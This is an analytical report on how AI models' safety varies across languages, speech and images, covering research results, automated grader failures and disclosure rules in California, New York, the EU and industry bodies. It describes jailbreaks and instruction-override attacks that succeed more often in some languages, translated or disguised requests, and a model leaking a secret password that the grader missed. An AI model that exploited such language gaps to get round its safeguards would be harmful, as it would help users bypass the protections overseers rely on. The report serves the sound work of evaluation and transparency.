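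The share of unsafe responses ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with earlier research. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

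Zhang and colleagues checked whether the Grok models looked safer in other languages only because they misunderstood the requests, and found signs of misunderstanding in 2.2% of responses. Removing those responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one point. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, this time including eight GPT configurations. So which models do worst in English depends partly on the prompts.

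To separate the possible causes, the researchers used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. They modelled the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

In the first inner bracket, *θ* is the model's general safety and *δ* is an adjustment for the language. In the second, *β* is the prompt's difficulty in English, *γ* is the general difficulty of the language, and *τ* is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. *α* measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the total to a probability.

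A high *τ* helps a developer by identifying a specific request that models handle badly in a particular language. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the prompts compared were harder in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The highest *τ* values were concentrated in subjects such as theft and weapons. Even a separate overall rate for Javanese, level 4 on the disclosure scale, would not show these differences between prompts.

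Responses also varied more between runs in low-resource languages, so a developer that runs each prompt once would get a less reliable result in Swahili than in English from the same number of prompts.

The effect of language also varies among open-weight models. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the success rate of harmful prompts against Olmo rose from 0% to 13.7% after translation, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. English results can therefore understate or overstate a model's vulnerability in other languages.

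### Attacks and web tools

In the Singapore-led exercise, safeguards were weaker against jailbreaks than in the other four categories. Japan's institute found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. Korean annotators examined 127 cases in which the results differed between Korean and English. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29.

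Newer models can have larger gaps. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested those four models, Grok 4.1 Fast and two image generators. They applied 30 known attacks to 100 harmful requests. Under one attack, Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese.

Zhang and colleagues found the reverse for Grok models, which were least safe in English. The results are compatible because the prompts differ. The examples Zhang and colleagues published are mostly plain questions, while Ma and colleagues disguised their requests. A model can refuse more plain requests in Chinese than in English and still be easier to trick with disguised requests in Chinese.

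xAI's card for the later Grok 4.20 names languages for its plain requests but not for its jailbreak tests, which is where the gap in Grok 4.1 Fast appeared.

Language also affects what models do with tools. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten models that could retrieve web pages, tested in seven languages. The models used the tool for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in other languages, and every model's average was higher in the other languages than in English. In four closed models, requiring an answer in the language of the retrieved page raised the share of harmful responses from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly in Chinese and Hindi. The recent Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI cards don't state a language for their main tests of agents, so readers can't tell whether those results include this effect.

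One possible explanation is that models recognise a harmful request in a low-resource language but fail to refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) presents evidence that models' internal activity distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in these languages. If this is also true of the largest models, safeguards that monitor internal activity may work better in Swahili than the models' own refusals. Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards work this way.

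### How automated graders miss failures

Most of the safety rates in developers' cards come from automated graders. In the Singapore-led exercise, people and an automated grader judged the same responses. They disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin Chinese at 10.6%. In Korean, French and Farsi, it was between 6.7% and 8.9%.

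The grader's errors most often involved responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway, which it often passed because of the warning. In one French test, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret revealed it by replying that the password was not "Delta012", and the grader passed the response. In Farsi, the grader missed refusals that came in the middle of a response. Farsi refusals often start with an explanation, perhaps because speakers can find a direct refusal impolite.

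Japan's institute published a full comparison for 400 Japanese responses from each model.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses, according to people | 81 (20.25%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable responses, according to the grader | 41 (10.25%) | 11 (2.75%) |
| Acceptable responses that the grader failed | 0 | 0 |

All of the grader's errors about acceptability made the models look safer. A card based on this grader would have reported about half of the first model's failures in Japanese and just over a third of the second's.

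Errors like these can also hide a gap between languages. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in English and 10% in Japanese. A grader that catches every English failure but only half of the Japanese ones would report 5% for both. Publishing separate rates would not reveal the gap unless the developer had also checked the grader in each language.

The exercise probably understates how well current graders perform. The partners chose their grader partly for its low cost, and people could see its verdicts while making their own. Zhang and colleagues' grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with two human evaluators on 93.2% and 96.6% of responses. However, they had native speakers only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and relied on Google Translate for other languages. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised one Grok configuration's unsafe rate from 28.8% to 32.7%. Google DeepMind reported a change of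 only 0.11 points in its multilingual row for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so switching graders could easily have a larger effect. Using the same grader for both models would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Eighteen languages, with the models as graders

Ma and colleagues' 18-language test measures how well chat models judge the safety of a prompt and response they are given, not how they respond to harmful requests themselves. A high score in Thai therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise harmful Thai text, but not that it would refuse to write it.

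The languages were Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish, Thai and Turkish. One dataset covers general harms in 17 of them. The other, which was unpublished at the time, covers 13 and draws on the AI rules and safety norms of the countries concerned. Scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful items a model flags with the share of flagged items that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1.

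| Model | General harms, prompts | General harms, responses | Regional rules, prompts | Regional rules, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Safety judgment on general harms transferred very well between languages. GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on prompts in all 17 languages. Regional rules were harder, with scores ranging from 0.74 in Japanese to 0.91 in Arabic and Portuguese.

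Ma and colleagues link the low scores in Japanese and Hindi to a divide between languages with more and fewer resources. This explanation seems incomplete, since on these prompts Gemini 3 Pro scored the same in French as in Hindi, and Qwen3-VL scored lower in French than in Hindi. Their summary gives Grok a multilingual score of 45.97%, the same as its score for regulatory compliance. The mean of Grok's four averages in the table is 61.75%, which would put it ahead of Doubao instead of last.

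### Doubts about translated prompts

Most multilingual tests start from English prompts, and translation can change a prompt's meaning. In the Singapore-led exercise, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it when translated into Malay. Zhang and colleagues found that the Bengali translation of a question about hot-wiring a car was about heating a car instead. A model that answers the Bengali question may be responding to a harmless request, even if the test counts the answer as a failure.

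Such errors are fairly common. When native speakers rated 945 translations for Zhang and colleagues, they found 40 poor or unintelligible and 66 with noticeable problems, 11% in total. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. Bad translations seem to explain some of the most extreme results but very little of the general pattern.

A correctly translated prompt can still be a poor test. The Cantonese annotator in the Singapore-led exercise judged responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a request meant to test copyright violation was legal. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme results and found cultural mismatches in 12, such as a Bengali request for someone's US Social Security number.

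Replacing foreign references in harmful prompts with local ones can make a model look safer. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, this lowered the prompts' success rate for five of seven leading open models on one test and six of seven on another, though it raised the rate for Apertus-8B. Translated tests may therefore somewhat overstate the danger for many models. Classifiers may be different. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites research in which English-centred classifiers did much worse once prompts were fully adapted to African languages.

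### Spoken requests outside English

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documents for 38 models that accept speech. Documents for 11 of the models described a safety evaluation and specified its languages, while those for three more addressed safety without specifying a language. Only three of the 38 models (8%) had a reported safety evaluation that went beyond English. The broadest, for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, included spoken tests in eight languages.

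The researchers then built their own test in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Volunteers recorded themselves reading harmful or stereotyped statements aloud and added a short typed question. For comparison, the researchers put the harmful content in text and paired it with silence or background noise.

Across eight models, 5.1% of responses were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Most of the gap came from open models. The worst was Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, with 28% of responses unsafe in French and Spanish, about 15 points more than in English. Spoken requests also led to more harmful responses than text. In 2024, OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with synthetic speech and found little difference between the two.

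The strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2) each gave unsafe responses no more than 3.1% of the time. This is especially reassuring for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google DeepMind's card has no safety row for audio. But another 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's responses were "safe by accident", Savoldi and colleagues' term for responses that are harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. Those responses could become unsafe as its understanding improves.

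All five languages are European and have plenty of digital text, so the gap could well be larger in spoken Hindi or Swahili.

### Images

Ma and colleagues also tested the chat models on requests that combine text and images. The table shows the percentage of safe responses. Four of the five text datasets were in English and one was in Chinese. The researchers don't state a language for the image tests.

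| Model | Text | Text and images | Text and images, with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59 | 92.14 | 97.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06 | 82.53 | 75.44 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09 | 72.04 | 58.68 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19 | 83.32 | 78.89 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60 | 67.97 | 68.34 |

The prompts differ between columns, so small differences mean little. The ten-point drop for Doubao is harder to attribute to the prompts, and its text score would not have predicted it. In the ordinary image tests, models differed most on harmful memes, with safe rates from 55.38% to 88.69%.

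The lower image score for Gemini 3 Pro is consistent with Google DeepMind's card, which reported that the model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with text but worse with images. The earlier GPT-5 models scored about 97% to 100% safe in OpenAI's own image tests, somewhat above the 92% that Ma and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 on different prompts.

The two image generators did much worse on 315 harmful prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro refused or produced a safe image 52% of the time, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time. The same report's summary gives these figures as 60% and 48%.

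Researchers have also built tests that combine images with several languages. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) uses matching pairs of images and text, and separates cases where the danger is mainly in the picture from those where it is mainly in the words. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) builds on one of the image tests that Ma and colleagues used. It translates both the typed questions and the words inside the pictures, giving 60,480 test items across 12 languages. Developers that already test images could use sets like these to publish a rate for each language, including for people who photograph a page in their own language and ask about it.

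## Rules, commitments and arguments about disclosure

Since January 2026, California law has required AI developers to publish the languages each new frontier model supports, but not the languages in which they tested the model's safety. New York will apply nearly the same rule from January 2027. European regulators can learn more about a model's tests, but mostly in confidence. The table compares these rules with a voluntary pledge that several large developers signed in New Delhi in February 2026.

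| | Supported languages | Supported modalities | Languages of safety tests | Modalities of safety tests | Who gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes | Outputs only | No | No | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Outputs only | No | No | The public |
| EU code, documentation form | No | Inputs and outputs | Perhaps, under "testing data" | Perhaps, under "testing data" | Authorities on request; businesses that build on the model get the supported modalities |
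| EU code, model report | No | Not as a separate item | Not by name | Yes, in the description of each test | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public gets a summary |
| New Delhi commitments | None reported | None reported | A promise to help develop tests | None reported | No reported duty to publish |

### California and New York

The California act requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model. According to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the report must include the model's release date, supported languages, "modalities of output" and intended uses.

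New York's list is almost identical. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers can put the required information in a system card or model card. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The governor signed this version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

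Both laws require disclosure of a model's output modalities but not its input modalities. For a model like Claude Fable 5.1, listing "text" would meet this requirement, telling a customer that the model can't speak but not whether it can read a photograph. The introduction to Anthropic's card for the model also specifies outputs but not inputs, and California's requirements may well be the reason.

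New York's act defines "deploy", "model weight" and "property", but not what it means for a model to support a language, so it is unclear how specific a developer has to be. A developer might name 60 languages, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, or write "most world languages", as Anthropic does in its material for developers. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will implement the act. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law, so it could suggest requiring developers to disclose the languages used in safety tests.

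The required summaries of catastrophic risk are unlikely to fill the gap. New York limits the term to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incidents must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. This definition does not cover how a chatbot responds in Korean to a suicidal teenager. Even for the risks it does cover, a developer can summarise its results without naming a language.

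New York's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could matter more, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break the law if it advertised its bioweapons safeguards as working in every language while knowing that they failed in some, but probably not if it didn't mention languages at all.

Developers in California and New York can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. New York requires the same.

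### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Both must still comply with the act, but they have to show this in other ways for the chapters they haven't signed.

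The code has two documents that could record what a developer tested. The first is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories can use to describe each model. It has separate tick boxes for text, image, audio and video inputs and outputs, but no field for supported languages. The only place a company might name languages is its description of training, testing and validation data, for which the Commission recommends about 200 words. "Testing data" may or may not include the prompts from safety tests.

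Authorities can request that description, but businesses building on the model receive only the list of modalities, not the description. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the information but doesn't require it. Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt, unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk.

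Business customers can also ask a signatory for further information that they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, which may be more useful. The signatory normally has to reply within 14 days. For example, a clinic's software supplier could ask whether anyone had tested the model's safety in spoken Portuguese. The developer could still refuse to reveal trade secrets, but it would be hard to argue that a list of languages is a trade secret.

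The second document is a confidential safety and security report that signatories send to the EU's AI Office for the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every such report to cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must run their tests "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", but the chapter doesn't mention human languages.

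It does contain two requirements from which a regulator could argue for multilingual tests. Signatories must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous behaviour as the people likely to misuse the model, who could easily translate their prompts. Their tests must also match the way they expect customers to use the model. Multilingual testing seems especially relevant to manipulation, because the concern is influence over large populations and the EU has 24 official languages. A test in English would reveal little about a model's ability to mislead voters in Hungary.

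The AI Office may be able to work out for itself which languages an evaluation used. For each relevant evaluation, the report has to include the results, how the company ran the test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. If one prompt in ten were in a language other than English, there would be a 59% chance that all five samples were in English, though the Office can ask for more.

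The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as no less safe than an earlier one.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The public in California therefore gets a list of the languages a developer supports, while EU regulators get evidence of the languages it tested, and ordinary customers in either place have no right to both.

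### The New Delhi commitments

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at India's AI Impact Summit, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Four Indian developers (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI) also signed. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

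One of the two commitments is about tracking how people and businesses use AI, and the other is about evaluations in more languages. The language commitment involves companies and governments working together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages and cultures, as quoted in the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

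How much the companies promised is debatable. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear but nonbinding requirement for developers to run multilingual evaluations. The quoted wording is weaker, since a company could satisfy it by helping to build a dataset without ever testing its own model on it. The stated aim is effectiveness, which need not include safety. A benchmark of farming advice in Marathi would fit the commitment, but it wouldn't show whether a model refuses to help with a crime in that language.

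Bhatia and colleagues don't mention any promise to publish results. They call for publication, which suggests they don't think the commitments already guarantee it.

### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief is much more detailed than any of these rules. It states that safety training rarely happens outside English, and the Forum represents companies that do safety training, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced hacking. Its recommendations would often make sense for more ordinary harms too, but the Forum doesn't extend them that far.

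The Frontier Model Forum accepts that nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth and suggests dividing them into tiers:

| Tier | Languages | Suggested coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources | Full |
| Second | Additional languages | Basic |
| Third | Low-resource languages | A minimum level of safety, plus targeted research |

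For jailbreaks, the Forum recommends testing more widely, because an attacker can use a language that hardly any customers speak. The tiers are therefore more sensible than a ranking by popularity alone. A developer could also use them in a system card, listing the languages in each tier and explaining what it tested in each.

The Forum also wants tests on weapons and hacking to measure how much a model adds to what its user could already do. This can depend on language. If a search in Khmer finds very little about a dangerous technique, a model's explanation in Khmer adds more than the same explanation would in English. The Forum therefore recommends measuring what people can find in each language without the model. An attacker could narrow the difference by searching in English and using a translation program.

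Local conditions also affect risk. The Forum gives the example that an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could really help an attacker in a country with few controls on access to biological materials. It also recommends checking automated graders separately in each language, and writing tests in that language instead of relying on translated English ones.

In its brief, the Forum recommends that developers report results by language and not as one overall score, but it doesn't specify whether the reports should be public. Its list of future work calls for standard disclosure norms that would make methods and "aggregate results" transparent while keeping sensitive test items private. An aggregate score for each language would satisfy both recommendations, while a single average over all languages would satisfy only the second.

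### How the members' own documents compare

The Forum's members had not adopted these recommendations in their main public documents by September. The cards that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published in August and September for their main new models have no separate safety results for individual languages. The closest match among these companies is Meta's Llama 3 paper, which included such results two years before the brief appeared.

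The comparison is worse for the subjects the brief covers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't name any language in their cards' descriptions of the main tests on weapons and hacking.

The companies didn't necessarily break a promise, since the Forum describes "emerging practices". Two months is also a short time to recruit a biologist fluent in Bengali. Members may be following the advice in private, since the Forum expects them to keep many of these tests confidential. But confidentiality is a poor explanation for not naming a language in which a developer tested ordinary refusals.

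### What the scorecards grade

Outside scorecards could put pressure on developers to disclose more. The best known, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests of dangerous capabilities to whistleblower policies, but none of the indicators is about which languages or modalities a company tested.

In the index's section on information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−, and Meta got a D+. The section's ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts and whether it has signed the EU code. Someone choosing a chatbot for customers in Jakarta can't use the B+ as evidence that Anthropic has disclosed how safe Claude is in Indonesian.

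Language coverage may still affect a grade indirectly. The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so one could mark a company down for testing only in English. The institute also gave them a guide to the relevant parts of the California and New York laws, though only as background.

The institute could add an indicator fairly easily, since it already collects system cards and surveys companies. It could ask each company to name the languages and modalities in its main safety tests. The question would also fit Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which focuses on what companies disclose.

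Another kind of scorecard tests the models directly. According to the Forum, the industry consortium MLCommons uses its AILuminate benchmark to assess models in 12 areas of harm in English, Chinese and French, and plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. If MLCommons tests the products that people use, its results could eventually make it less important for developers to disclose their own coverage of those eight languages.

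### Would naming weak languages help attackers?

A developer might reasonably worry that a table of results by language would show an attacker where to start.

The Forum has a related but narrower concern that test items on weapons and hacking can contain dangerous details, and that every additional translator or translation service that handles them could leak them. This is a good reason to keep the prompts private, but not to withhold the names of the languages.

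The worry that disclosure helps attackers seems weak for ordinary harms. Someone with a short program can send the same request in 60 languages and see which one works, and academic papers already name Swahili and Javanese as languages in which many models do badly. Most customers have neither the time nor the skills to check, so secrecy hides more from them than from attackers.

The argument against publishing results for each language is stronger for weapons. A developer may ban an account that keeps asking about pathogens, so an attacker can't try every language freely, and a public table of results would spare the attacker some risky attempts. The developer could instead publish the list of languages it tested, give the rates for each language to regulators, and release those rates after fixing the problem. The California, New York and EU rules all leave room to withhold such details.

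Vague disclosure can be the worst compromise between full disclosure and none. Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 3.8 Flash had become less safe in languages other than English, without naming them. An attacker can act on that by trying a few languages, while a business with Korean customers can't tell whether Korean is affected.

### The cost of testing more languages

The Forum's point about 7,000 languages is true, but it concerns how much to test. A developer that tested two languages can name both in a sentence. Disclosure takes a lot of work only when readers expect a reliable result for each language, and even then the amount of work depends greatly on the level of detail.

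If a model fails on about 5% of harmful prompts, a developer would need about 460 independent responses per language to estimate that rate to within two percentage points, or roughly 27,000 for the 60 languages on ChatGPT's list. Estimating the rate that precisely for each of 16 types of harm in each language would take about 440,000. Zhang and colleagues collected about 1.9 million responses for their academic study, so a large company could easily collect either number.

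Checking the responses is harder. At two minutes per response, fluent speakers would need about 90 hours, spread over 60 languages, to review a tenth of the smaller set. They would need nearly 1,500 hours to review a tenth of the larger set. Both are modest for a company with millions of users, although finding and training the reviewers would take additional time.

Tests on weapons and hacking are harder to extend to many languages. The Forum points out that each language needs people who are both fluent and expert in the subject, and that export controls may restrict who can see the prompts. It is reasonable to test a few languages well in these areas, and the developer can still name the languages it tested.

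### Does safety carry over from English?

If a model's safety training works equally well in every language, there is less need to test each language. OpenAI made a cautious version of this claim about GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a much newer model, give it some support.

The Forum disagrees with relying on it, warning that a model's behaviour in English may not match its behaviour in other languages. Outside tests have found gaps in both directions. Results for a few languages can't show how a model behaves in the rest, particularly when the tested languages all have plenty of digital text.

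Developers could publish evidence that bears on this disagreement. A company that believes its English results carry over to other languages could use them to predict the rates in five languages very unlike English, then report how close the predictions came. Good predictions would let it defend testing fewer languages. It would have to check its safeguard classifiers separately.

### Would anyone read it?

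Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is already more than 200 pages long, and few customers will read all of it. Adding a paragraph about languages to the description of every test would lengthen the card and might not make it more useful.

Reporting language and modality coverage doesn't take much space. A table of results for seven languages has eight rows, including the heading. The EU's documentation form uses tick boxes for modalities and suggests word limits for most longer answers. A developer could use the same format to describe its safety tests on the first page of a model card.

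Where a disclosure appears probably matters more than its length. OpenAI put its frankest statement about GPT-4's languages in a footnote, which readers can easily miss. A card can be useful even if not everyone reads it, because if it includes the table, a journalist, procurement officer or researcher can find it and explain it to others.

### What buyers and regulators need

Bhatia and colleagues make the most direct case for fuller disclosure. They want companies to periodically publish the details and data of their internal evaluations, and to tell the communities that helped with them what has improved. Without this information, a hospital or ministry has little basis for deciding whether a model suits the people it serves.

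They would want more than a list of languages. They argue that a health service planning to offer reproductive health advice in Tagalog should test that subject with the barriers and customs of the Philippines in mind. They also point out that a health test written for the West and translated into an Indian language may leave out questions about tuberculosis that Indian patients would ask. A published safety score for Tagalog could therefore give the health service too much confidence.

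The warning is fair, but the score would still help. It would show whether the developer had tested Tagalog at all, and it would give the health service a baseline for its own tests. If the score were bad, the service might decide not to start the project.

Bhatia and colleagues also want independent testing, and object to developers choosing their own evaluators. The EU code partly meets these demands for the most severe risks. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them for publishing. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Researchers who speak Bengali or Amharic could use that access to test languages the developer had left out, but the developer still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

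Voluntary disclosure gives companies a reason to be vague, because precise disclosures are easier to criticise. Anyone can work out what share of the languages in Claude's menu Anthropic's main safety test covers, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for ChatGPT. On disclosure in general, New York's legislators found that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information, and concluded that standard, mandatory disclosures were necessary.

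A law requiring a safety result for every supported language could make things worse, because the easiest way to comply would be to list fewer languages as supported. The model would still answer in Swahili, as Llama 4 probably does, but Swahili speakers would lose the developer's promise of support and still have no safety test in their language. Requiring developers to name the languages and input types they tested, whether or not they list them as supported, would avoid most of this problem.
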